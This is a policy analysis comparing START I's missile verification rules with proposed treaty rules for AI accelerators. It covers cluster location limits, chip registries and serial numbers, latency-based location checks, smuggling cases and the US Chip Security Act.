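The counterpart of START I's restricted area for AI accelerators would be a rule that anyone with more than a certain number of them must keep them at a data center that the government has declared to other countries. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote such a rule in treaty language in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The institute is a California research group that wants governments to halt the development of AI far more capable than humans. The draft assumes a coalition led by the United States and China.

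The draft would require any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s to be at a declared site open to inspectors. The H100 is an NVIDIA accelerator that cost about $30,000 in 2025, and a faster chip counts as more than one H100. A cluster here means a set of accelerators that are in one place or work together over a network.

### What the missile rule relied on

Under START I, one misplaced launcher was enough to infer a violation because of the characteristics of launchers, almost none of which accelerators share.

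| Property | Mobile launcher | AI accelerator |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Heavy truck or railcar | Small enough for one person to carry |
| View from above | Visible on the road | Under a roof |
| Number | 321 in the Soviet Union in 1990 | More than 100,000 in the largest data centers |
| Owner | Armed forces | Mostly companies |
| Civilian use | None | Running AI models for businesses, researchers and the public |
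| Support equipment | Shelters, loading vehicles and a crew | 700 watts of power and some cooling; fast networks in a large cluster |
| What one hidden item can do | Deliver one to ten nuclear warheads | Reach the draft's limit on training after 32 years |

Scher and colleagues would ban any training run larger than the limit in the last row, 10²⁴ operations (individual calculations such as additions and multiplications). An H100 working at half its top speed would take 32 years to perform that many, so a single hidden accelerator is close to harmless. American analysts, by contrast, had reason to care about every hidden SS-25, because a single one could destroy a city.

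Counting every accelerator would be hopeless today. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers alone had brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China by late 2025, and *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) found that restricted chips were still arriving.

Ownership also makes enforcement harder. START I bound two governments whose armed forces could order crews to park where the treaty required. An accelerator rule would bind companies, universities and private individuals, so each government would first have to enforce it at home. The draft is meant to make this easier by letting owners keep their chips. Large data centers could stay where they are, with monitors, while the owners of small clusters would move their chips into a bigger data center and use them remotely.

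### A large cluster needs a building

Accelerators become easier to find when thousands of them work together. The next table uses Scher and colleagues' figures for power and speed and their rough judgments about detection. The power figures cover the chips but not cooling or other equipment.

| H100s in the cluster | Power | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Finding the cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
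| 100,000 | 70 megawatts | 3 hours | Easy |
| 10,000 | 7 megawatts | 28 hours | Probably possible for intelligence services |
| 1,000 | 700 kilowatts | 12 days | Unclear |
| 100 | 70 kilowatts | 4 months | May be quite difficult |
| 16 | 11 kilowatts | 2 years | Harder still |

Under the draft, twelve H100s in an office are legal, but an undeclared cluster of 10,000 is a violation wherever it is, even if nobody knows how many accelerators the country has. START I's inference therefore applies to clusters but not to single chips, and it works best for clusters that could train a powerful model quickly. The United Nations' *verification of frontier ai* (2025) argues for monitoring computing power rather than data or algorithms because large-scale AI development needs big physical installations.

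AI accelerators are harder to identify from photographs than SS-25 missiles were, because a photograph shows the missile truck itself but only the outside of a data center. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that satellite pictures probably won't distinguish AI data centers from other data centers, and may not even distinguish them from other industrial buildings. Infrared pictures can help, because a data center whose chips run all day may stay within a narrow range of temperatures. In most cases, though, someone still has to go inside to confirm what the building contains.

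Suppose a country has 300 undeclared buildings that each use at least 7 megawatts, and one of them contains 10,000 hidden H100s. Inspectors are allowed to visit 15 buildings a year, which matches START I's annual quota of data update inspections. If they choose at random, they have a 5 percent chance of picking the right building in a year. If infrared images, sales records and interviews narrow the list to 30, the chance rises to 50 percent.

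A government could also put the cluster inside a factory that already uses a lot of power. A large aluminum smelter uses hundreds of megawatts, so another 7 would be hard to notice. Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors might have to visit every smelter. They worry less about buried power lines, because satellites could see the digging.

At declared sites, the power supply could set a maximum, as shelters did under START I. If a site's power lines and cooling can support only 7 megawatts of chips, its owner can't run 12,000 H100s there, regardless of what the owner has declared. This maximum is looser than START I's, since newer chips do more computation per watt and a chip in storage uses no power.

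### Sixteen chips or several thousand

Under the draft, each government would have 120 days to find its clusters, list them and bring them to declared sites. It would then update the list at least every 90 days. Inspectors should be able to reach any site within about 12 hours of landing at an international airport.

START I kept launchers in small groups so that satellites could count them. By contrast, the draft lets the coalition order a government to gather its chips into fewer sites, because inspectors would count the chips and can visit only a limited number of sites.

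The limit of 16 is a compromise. It exempts nearly all private individuals, and a cluster that small would need two years to reach the banned 10²⁴ operations. But Scher and colleagues expect clusters near the limit to be hard to find, and their timetable reflects this. They would register clusters of more than 10,000 H100s on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10, those above 100 by day 100, and the rest by the end of two years. The treaty text allows only 120 days for all of them, so a government on schedule would be in violation for most of the first two years.

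The delay would leave out few chips, since most accelerators are in a small number of large facilities. The legal problem is more important, because if every country has unregistered clusters of 50 chips in the first year, finding one wouldn't be evidence of bad faith.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper, covers only projects that use thousands of accelerators for several months, partly to avoid intruding on smaller users. It divides verification into checking what declared data centers do and making sure that nobody has a hidden data center or a large scattered collection of chips.

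In one proposal, satellite pictures supplement six stronger methods. Three of these depend on technology in or attached to the chips, and a government could probably get around them until engineers make substantial progress. The other three (whistleblower programs, interviews with staff and ordinary intelligence work) could start much sooner. But whistleblowers may never come forward if a secret project is small and its staff are loyal.

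*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, concludes that governments could verify rules on AI in data centers within a few years if they made a serious effort. One scheme it describes would install special hardware in data centers and build another data center that both sides have verified. That would help inspectors find out what known sites are doing, but it would help much less with finding unknown ones. IFP, a Washington think tank, recommends that American intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor computing power without the other side's cooperation, which would address this second, harder problem.

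### A cluster in 63 buildings

A government could split 1,000 H100s among 63 small offices, with at most 16 in each. The chips in each office would use about as much power as a home charger for an electric car, and each office would be legal on its own. But if the chips train one model together over the internet, the draft counts them as a single cluster, which makes the arrangement illegal. The draft also bars governments from rotating small stocks of chips among sites to defeat monitoring.

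Training this way is slow because the chips must constantly exchange results. But even if the connections cut the speed to a tenth, the 1,000 chips would reach 10²⁴ operations in about four months.

More sites mean more chances of discovery. If each office independently had a 1 percent chance of discovery a year, there would be a 47 percent chance that someone discovered at least one that year. One hidden launcher would have proved a violation of START I, but 16 chips in an office would be legal, so inspectors would still have to show that the chips belonged to a larger network, using evidence from the data traffic, the software or someone who knew about the project.

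Scattering is harder for larger projects. To hide 10,000 H100s this way, a government would need 625 offices and people to look after them, any of whom could reveal the project.

### Rented and stored chips

A company could rent 5,000 H100s at a declared data center in another country. All the chips would be at their registered location, but the location rule would not limit what the customer did with them. START I did not have this problem because it counted a launcher's presence at a base. With rented accelerators, inspectors also need to know who is using them and for what.

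*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes that cloud companies check their customers' identities, in addition to physical audits of data centers. Scher and colleagues would have monitors determine whether chips are running existing models or training new ones. A customer could still split a project among several cloud companies under different names, though the project would face the same slow connections as the 63 offices. Countries outside the agreement could rent out their chips, so a treaty between the United States and China would need the cooperation of other countries with large data centers.

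Chips in storage are harder to find than chips in use because they use no power and give off no heat. The draft agreement counts a stored or broken accelerator as a working one until someone has certified its destruction. A warehouse with 10,000 undeclared H100s would violate the agreement even if nobody had plugged them in. Satellite images would show only a warehouse, so inspectors would have to rely mainly on sales records.

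The stored chips can't train anything until their owner has somewhere to run them. If the owner has to build a data center first, other countries should have months of warning. They might have much less if the government keeps an ordinary data center nearby and replaces its computers with the accelerators.

### Secret military sites

Governments could exchange the coordinates of military data centers without making them public, as they did with missile bases under START I. This would reveal little about the biggest sites, because foreign intelligence services probably already know where they are, but much more about a few hundred accelerators in a command bunker.

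If an agreement exempted military sites altogether, a government could claim that any undeclared cluster was an exempt one, so finding a cluster would no longer prove a violation. A safer exemption would cover a fixed number of sites and cap the power that each could use. Inspectors could check the power lines from outside without learning what the computers were doing.

Armed forces would resist letting inspectors any further in. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) argues that access that reassures a rival can also reveal weaknesses the rival could exploit in a war. It cites the 1963 talks on banning nuclear tests, when the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. They never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, which would have required inspections.

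Unlike a mobile missile launcher, a declared data center also can't be moved in a crisis. Some supporters of declared sites want them to be vulnerable. Scher and colleagues say that concentrated chips would be easier to disable if a country broke the agreement. AI 2040's *Plan A*, a scenario in which the United States and China make a deal in 2029, deliberately creates "mutually assured compute destruction", presumably a standoff in which each side could destroy the other's data centers.

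This may deter cheating, but it makes the rule much harder to accept for a government that regards its accelerators as military assets, because that government would lose both secrecy and protection against an attack.

### When training needs less computation

START I's limits meant the same thing in 2009 as in 1991, but a threshold for accelerators becomes less effective over time because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. Scher and colleagues cite a historical estimate that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls by two-thirds each year.

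Training a frontier model may also take less compute than many people thought. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, reports that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the state of the art, took less than 10²⁶ operations to train. Kaplan adds that public estimates have usually been too high.

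At the speeds in the table above, 10,000 H100s could perform 10²⁶ operations in about four months. If the threefold trend continues, matching that run's result in the same time would take about 1,100 H100s in 2028, 120 in 2030 and 14 in 2032. The cluster needed would shrink from one that intelligence services could probably find to one too small for the draft to cover.

The day after Kaplan's article appeared, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, called the figures bad news for agreements that depend on monitoring computing power. One commenter replied that Kaplan had written about most of the models, not all, so the most capable ones may have needed more than 10²⁶ operations. The commenter argued that what matters is how much computation the dangerous capabilities require. That is right, but a higher requirement only delays the problem. If a dangerous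 model needs ten times as much computation, the threefold trend makes up the difference in about two years.

The trend matters less for a rule that targets only the newest models. The computation used to train frontier models has doubled roughly every six months for a decade, according to the United Nations brief, so such a rule could keep its threshold or even raise it if the spread of older capabilities were acceptable. But a rule meant to keep unmonitored actors from gaining a particular capability has to lower its threshold every year.

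*Keep the Future Human* (2023) would let an international agency lower the threshold to compensate for better algorithms. The agency would soon struggle to detect clusters, because each reduction adds many small ones that are harder to find. Scher and colleagues would therefore also ban research that makes training more efficient, although ideas are even easier to hide than chips. They admit that banning research is normally a bad idea, but without a ban they expect ordinary home computers to become dangerous eventually, and they consider monitoring those morally undesirable.

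Limiting the models themselves might avoid some of this. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed limits based on how well a model predicts text. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a researcher at the evaluation group METR who thinks this is much better than limiting computation, because so much recent progress comes from efficiency. But inspectors could test only models they already knew about, so they would still have to look for chips to find a secret project.

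### The case against confinement

START I's location rules did not burden civilians, who had no use for mobile missile launchers. A limit of 16 H100s would affect many legitimate users. A university laboratory with three eight-H100 servers would exceed it, as would any company with a single NVIDIA GB200 NVL72 rack, which holds 72 accelerators.

Scher and colleagues don't think moving such chips to a shared data center would be a heavy burden, since many businesses already rent theirs that way. That seems fair for a software company, but it is less convincing for a hospital that keeps patient records on its own machines, or a factory that can't let its robots stop whenever the connection fails.

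Rules on how chips are used could be more disruptive than rules on where they are kept. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), an overview by a non-specialist, says that the tools for checking what chips are doing aren't ready. A ban on training today would therefore probably mean shutting down data centers and relying on inspectors and satellites to confirm the shutdown. People who only wanted to use existing models would lose access too.

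Concentrating chips also concentrates power, because a government that knows where every cluster is and has monitors inside can decide who may use AI and for what. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this danger but argue that an unrestricted race to build superhuman AI would be worse, because it could put a few people in control of the most powerful technology ever made. Their argument is reasonable if such AI is both close and likely to be catastrophic. To someone who doubts either, the surveillance would bring little benefit.

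Raising the threshold to 1,000 H100s would avoid much of the harm by exempting most laboratories and small businesses, and it would still cover most of the world's accelerators. Inspectors would also no longer have to search for clusters the size of a few servers. With today's methods, a cluster just under that limit would need about three years for a run of 10²⁶ operations. If the threefold trend continues, by 2028 it could match the result in a little over four months, so governments that started with this threshold would have about two years to learn how to find smaller clusters.

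## Serial numbers, transfer notices and location checks for AI accelerators

A list of declared sites is useful only if inspectors also know which accelerators belong at each one. The parties to START I built a similar record for missiles from factory counts, serial numbers and movement notices. Accelerators are harder to track because there are vastly more of them and they change hands more often. They are easier to track in one respect, because a chip connected to a network can help prove its identity and approximate location.

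### Counting at the factory exit

Monitors would have few plants to watch. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, makes most of the advanced accelerators produced outside China, and SMIC makes Huawei's in China. There are also few packaging plants, which join each processor to its memory.

Because these parts come from different factories, an agreement would need a rule on which of them counts as the accelerator. The natural equivalent of a missile's first stage is the die, the piece of silicon that does the computing. An H100's die measures about 814 square millimeters, so a standard wafer holds about 60. If a factory ships 10,000 wafers to a packaging plant, the plant can make at most about 600,000 processors. If it reports 450,000, there should be about 150,000 rejects, and someone would have to check those too. Manufacturers routinely sell processors with faulty sections switched off, so a government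 could salvage dies that it had reported as scrap.

Counting chips as they leave the factory would miss every chip sold before the count began. START I had the same problem with older missiles, on a much smaller scale. The count could also assign a chip to the wrong owner. In 2024 TSMC stopped supplying a Chinese company, Sophgo, after analysts found a processor matching Sophgo's order inside a Huawei accelerator. Monitors at TSMC would have counted that processor correctly without knowing who would receive it.

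Chips soon become hard to trace after they leave the factory. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, explain that some customers buy from the chip's designer, some from server builders such as Dell, and others from a scattered network of small resellers. They think tracing every chip through its paperwork is not feasible, and paperwork can be forged. Under US law, NVIDIA is not responsible for what a reseller does with a chip unless NVIDIA knows the reseller plans to divert it. Baker and colleagues would therefore combine chip tracing with tamper-proof servers that run only permitted work, so that if one defense against hidden clusters failed, the other might still work.

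### Identity

As with missiles, a dishonest owner could copy a serial number. American prosecutors allege that this happened with AI servers. In March 2026 they charged three men affiliated with the server builder Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald's account of the indictment, the scheme used non-working replica servers, with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers, in place of machines already sent to China. One of the men allegedly impersonated an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection.

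A cryptographic key is much harder to copy than a sticker. Advanced accelerators contain a private key, a secret number that the chip can use to sign a message. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but can't produce one. A replica with no working chip can't sign a message, so an inspector can expose it by switching it on and asking for a signature.

A skilled attacker with the chip in a laboratory may still be able to extract the key. Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, note that NVIDIA's system was not designed to resist such advanced attacks, which might use ion beams or laser microscopes. A decoy holding the stolen key could then answer from the declared site while the real chip ran elsewhere.

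Tee and Happel propose identifying chips by tiny manufacturing differences instead. Their program makes different parts of a chip race to increase a shared counter, and the order in which they finish varies from chip to chip. The manufacturer records the results before selling the chip. A later check uses one of many possible starting numbers, so the owner can't simply replay an old answer.

In a test on 24 NVIDIA H200s, a single run of the program identified the right chip 98.8 percent of the time, and the better match from two runs was right every time. These results are promising, but a single-run check of 1,000 chips would misidentify about 12. The two-run result comes from so few chips that the true error rate could be as high as 1.5 percent, and a larger collection would probably contain more chips that nearly match each other.

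The program is also slow for measuring distance. It takes about 2.9 seconds to run, and a 1 percent variation in that time is 29 milliseconds, long enough for a signal to travel 2,900 kilometers through optical fiber and back. For now, it is better suited to identifying the chip that answers than to locating it.

Repairs complicate any registry because each replacement gives a dishonest owner a chance to report a working chip as broken and sell it. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 NVIDIA accelerators in which operators replaced about 0.45 percent a year. At that rate, a site with 100,000 would replace around 450 annually. To prevent such false reports, the registry could follow Scher and colleagues' draft and keep counting a broken chip until someone certifies its destruction.

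Inspectors could also test the registry without visiting a site. Avellar and Grunewald suggest choosing serial numbers at random and giving the owner 24 to 48 hours to ship those chips to a nearby US embassy or similar office. If 5 percent of an owner's chips had gone to China, a request for 50 would have a 92 percent chance of including at least one of them. Staff there would have to check the chips carefully, since a smuggler could move an identifier from one chip to another.

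### Which movements need a notice

An agreement on accelerators could borrow START I's distinction between relocations, which needed notices, and routine movements by truck, which did not.

| Movement | Closest missile rule | Possible rule for accelerators |
|---|---|---|
| Between racks at one site | Routine movement by truck | No notice |
| Repair swap | Change in data | Both identifiers in the site's next regular update |
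| Sale without a move | None | New owner's name within a few days |
| Transfer between declared sites | Relocation | Notice before departure and after arrival |
| Export | Transit | The same, with both governments informed |
| Scrapping | Destruction of a missile | Advance notice, so that inspectors can watch or check the remains |

Reporting each chip separately would be impractical. If five million accelerators each moved once every five years, there would be a million movements a year. Moving them in batches of 1,000 would require only 1,000 notices a year, each with a list of identifiers attached. The United States and Russia exchanged more notices than that in New START's first year.

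Some of this reporting already exists. American exporters file the details of each shipment electronically before it leaves. Avellar and Grunewald note that these filings show how much has been shipped over time, not what is at a site today. One group of approved foreign data centers must also keep inventory logs and report every six months, the same interval as START I's full data updates. Extending that duty to other large sites would probably be easier than creating a new one.

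Chip owners could give more detail before a shipment than missile crews could before a move, because a list of the chips on a truck does not help anyone destroy a nuclear force. The route should still stay private to reduce the risk of theft, since 1,000 H100s were worth about $30 million in 2025.

### Suspending the rules in an emergency

An emergency clause like START I's would do little to protect a data center, which can't disperse. A government at war might still want such a clause, since regular replies from chips reveal that a site is running.

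Suspension would also be more dangerous than it was for missiles. Inspectors can still find a launcher hidden during a crisis once inspections resume. But a forbidden training run can finish before then, and its owner can copy the resulting model onto a few disks. At the speeds in the previous section, 10,000 H100s could complete about 26 training runs of 10²⁴ operations each in a 30-day suspension.

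New START's temporary exemption for a single facility would be a better model. The owner would have to explain the exemption and keep the chips at the exempt site switched off, which monitors could check from the power supply. A site with a broken internet connection would be more like a stranded truck, so the owner would report the problem and let inspectors come to the chips.

### How a reply limits a chip's distance

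The most developed form of location verification measures how long a chip takes to answer a message:

1. Before the sale, the manufacturer records the chip's public key.
2. A landmark server, a trusted computer at a known place, sends the chip an unpredictable number.
3. The chip signs the number with its private key and sends it back.
4. The server checks the signature, which rules out a reply prepared in advance or signed with another key.
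5. The server converts the time taken into a maximum distance.

Light in optical fiber covers about 200 kilometers per millisecond. If *t* is the total time in milliseconds and *c* is the shortest time in which the chip could have produced its signature, the greatest possible distance in kilometers is

*d* = 200 × (*t* − *c*) / 2

With *t* = 10 and *c* set to zero, the chip is within 1,000 kilometers of the server. Setting *c* to zero is the cautious choice, because overestimating it would make the circle too small. It is even more cautious to use 300 kilometers per millisecond, the speed of light in a vacuum, in case the owner has a radio link. This raises the limit to 1,500 kilometers.

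An owner can make a chip appear farther away by delaying its reply, but can't make the signal travel faster than light. Suppose a smuggler claims that a chip in Shenzhen is in Singapore, about 2,600 kilometers away. A query from a server in Singapore and the chip's reply would take at least 26 milliseconds in total over fiber. A reply within 2 milliseconds of the query would put the chip within 200 kilometers of the server, or within 300 if the signal traveled at the speed of light in a vacuum, which rules out China.

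The same 2 milliseconds would prove much less in Hanoi, which is less than 150 kilometers from the Chinese border. Avellar and Grunewald recommend dense networks of servers near high-risk countries. With several servers, the chip must be in the area where all their circles overlap.

Cables rarely run straight, so the true distance is usually well below the maximum. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a way to narrow the area using records of how long replies from different places normally take. These estimates are more precise but easier to fool. A smuggler with an unusually fast private line could make a chip appear closer than it is, though the maximum distance would still hold.

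Someone who takes over a landmark server can falsify its measurements. Rivals in a treaty would not trust a server that only the other side controlled, so they would probably need paired servers and accept a location only when the results from both agreed.

A valid reply shows that the holder of a particular key was inside a given circle at a particular time. It doesn't show what the chip is computing or for whom. Chips that are in a box or that a smuggler has disconnected can't reply, so a missing reply has to trigger an inquiry, much as a launcher missing from a base count needed an explanation.

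In 2025, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rated the method as relatively imprecise and estimated that it would take two to four years. Progress has been faster. Avellar and Grunewald report that a rudimentary version has worked on H100s, and they say the method could be ready within about a year. They estimate that the chip software would cost under $1 million to develop and the servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, which is very little for an industry of this size.

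### Smuggling cases

The known cases are large enough to matter for an agreement on AI training. The next table converts their reported values into accelerators at $30,000 each. The resulting counts are rough and probably too high, because some of the money pays for other server parts.

| Case | Reported value | Approximate accelerators |
|---|---|---|
| H100s and H200s in a smuggling operation that the US Justice Department shut down | $160 million | 5,300 |
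| NVIDIA chips that entered China, according to the Financial Times | $1 billion | 33,000 |
| Charges against three people in March 2026 | $2.5 billion | 83,000 |

The first two figures come from PC Gamer's *Nvidia has built location tracking tech*, and the third from *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*. Even in the smallest case, the 5,300 chips could reach 10²⁴ operations in a little over two days if they were all H100s in one cluster.

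A newer case concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought NVIDIA chips. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six affiliates to its Entity List, which restricts their access to American technology, because it suspected them of diverting chips to China (Stanciuc (2026), *US blacklists Megaspeed*). The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang’s Nvidia comeback tour takes him to a hostile Congress* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that NVIDIA's advanced Blackwell processors had reached a Chinese data center with ties to Megaspeed. On 3 December NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators he believed that computers containing NVIDIA chips were being smuggled into China (Mollman (2026), *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He maintained that NVIDIA had complied with the export rules.

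### Law and practice in December 2026

NVIDIA needs a license from the Commerce Department to ship its advanced accelerators to customers in China. No US law yet requires the chips to have location checks. The Chip Security Act would come closest, but it had not become law by early December 2026.

Lawmakers introduced the bill in May 2025. PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act* describes a Senate version that would have required location verification within 180 days and made exporters report any chip that had been diverted, tampered with or moved from its licensed location. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved its own version on 26 March 2026, the week after the Super Micro indictment, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). By November, lawmakers were considering adding the bill to the annual defense act.

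The House version is weaker than the phrase "location verification" suggests. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) points out that the Commerce Department would have a year to act and could choose from several mechanisms. A draft published by the House Rules Committee (2025) lists periodic audits, certification by American companies that control the chips, timed replies to a landmark server, and other methods that the department approves. The department could therefore satisfy the bill without timing any replies. Rehman, who has no legal training, also objects that "periodic" audits need not be surprise audits, so an owner could move illegal chips out beforehand, and she is right that the wording allows this. START I's inspectors named a base only after they had arrived in the country, to prevent this kind of evasion.

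In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the tracking requirements potentially infeasible. But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said that NVIDIA's representatives had told him privately that tracking was feasible, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). They put nothing in writing, but NVIDIA's later actions support Foster's account.

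NVIDIA announced optional monitoring software for data centers in December 2025. On 30 November 2026, the day before Huang's first hearing in Congress, it made the software, Fleet Intelligence, compulsory for "neoclouds" outside the United States, newer companies that rent out accelerators (Martin, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, 2026). The system uses reply times and server data to judge whether chips are where they should be, and it covers more than 100,000 chips, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). One of the largest data centers holds about that many. 凤凰网's *英伟达出手！强制海外客户部署GPU定位工具* (2026) adds that NVIDIA did not give a start date or say whether the rule covers all older equipment.

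Location checks would also not prevent remote use of rented chips. At the Senate hearing, chairman Tim Scott described reports of Chinese developers remotely using advanced chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). The Commerce Department has issued new rules on remote access, which NVIDIA plans to apply worldwide.

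China has treated location checks as a security threat. Its main cybersecurity regulator summoned NVIDIA to ask whether the company's chips contained backdoors, hidden features that might give the United States access, and NVIDIA said they did not. Beijing has also put up its own barriers to NVIDIA's chips and promotes Chinese suppliers. A tracking system run only by American officials and an American company is therefore a poor model for a treaty with China, even if the technology works.

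### Objections to tracking chips

Owners may not want a manufacturer or a foreign government to know where their computers are. This objection is fairly weak for a large data center, whose location is seldom secret, but stronger for a small company or a sensitive laboratory. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a more private method for chips attached to a secure device. The device measures its distance from a landmark, possibly without identifying itself, and certifies only that it is in a permitted area. This would work well for export controls, which mainly concern the country a chip is in, but less well for an agreement that assigns each chip to one site.

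Another worry is that location-checking software could let hackers in or let a government switch chips off. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* says the bill may not be read as requiring a kill switch or geofencing, which limits where a chip can run. Reuters also found software experts who thought location checks were possible without weakening a chip's security, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips*. These replies show that a safe design is possible, but some manufacturers may not build one. Outside experts would need to examine the software, and the only thing a chip should accept from a landmark is a number to sign.

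Chips already sold are harder to cover. The H100 trial suggests that a software update could bring some older models into the system, but owners would have to install it, and smugglers won't. A registry could start with the chips that owners declare and treat any other chip found in a large cluster as unexplained. Unregistered chips would then matter less as they wore out or fell behind newer ones, though better training methods would keep old chips useful for longer.

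Buyers might also stop trusting a seller who can locate its products. Supporters of the bill, including the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, reply that officials could approve more exports if they could check where the chips went. That argument is plausible for Malaysia or Indonesia, whose companies want chips that the US government might otherwise withhold. It will not persuade the Chinese government, which already distrusts the chips and wants to replace them.

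### Moving 1,000 accelerators

Suppose an agreement adapts START I's relocation rule, and a company wants to move 1,000 H100s from Site A to Site B, 1,200 kilometers away in the same country. The registry lists 8,000 accelerators at A and 4,000 at B. The chips are in 125 eight-chip servers that weigh about 16 tonnes in total, so one or two trucks can carry them.

On 2 June, 24 hours before departure, the company gives notice of the two sites, the date and all 1,000 identifiers. That evening, a landmark near site A sends the chips a challenge. All of them reply within 1 millisecond, which puts them within 100 kilometers of the landmark.

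From 3 to 5 June, workers switch off the servers and load them onto a truck. While the servers are off, nobody can check the chips' locations. A tracker on the truck would show where the truck went, but not whether the chips were still in it.

The servers reach B on 6 June, and the company reports their arrival. Under the agreement, every chip must answer from B within five days of leaving A. By the morning of 8 June, 994 have replied to a landmark beside the site within 1 millisecond. A reply relayed from A would have taken at least 12 milliseconds. The company says the other six broke on the way, and an inspector comes to look at them. The registry now shows 7,000 accelerators at A and 5,000 at B, including those six.

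If thieves had replaced 200 of the chips with dummies in transit, 200 keys would not have responded by the five-day deadline. Under START I's deadlines, it could have taken 27 days to learn that a missile had not arrived. But the check only reveals the loss, and by then the chips could be on another continent.

The deadline also matters because chips, unlike missiles, can do useful work during a long transfer. If the company had START I's full 25 days, it could plug the 1,000 H100s in at a secret building, perform 10²⁴ operations in 12 days, repeat this, and still deliver every chip to B on time. In five days, the chips could perform only about 40 percent of 10²⁴ operations.

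Even the shorter deadline would not be enough if the company moved 10,000 chips at once, because they could perform 10²⁴ operations in 28 hours. An agreement would need to cap the number of chips in transit, as START I did with its 15 percent limit on relocating trucks. It would also have to count successive shipments together, because a company could train a model on one batch, save its progress, and continue on the next batch a week later. Seals on the servers, or an escort for large shipments, would make training in transit much harder.

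The company could still get past the timing check by installing 200 of the chips in an undeclared building 40 kilometers from Site B and relaying their replies. The detour would add only 0.4 milliseconds, so the replies could arrive within the permitted time. An inspector could catch this by going to Site B, picking 20 of the 1,000 identifiers at random and asking to see those chips. There is about a 99 percent chance that at least one of the 20 would be in the other building.
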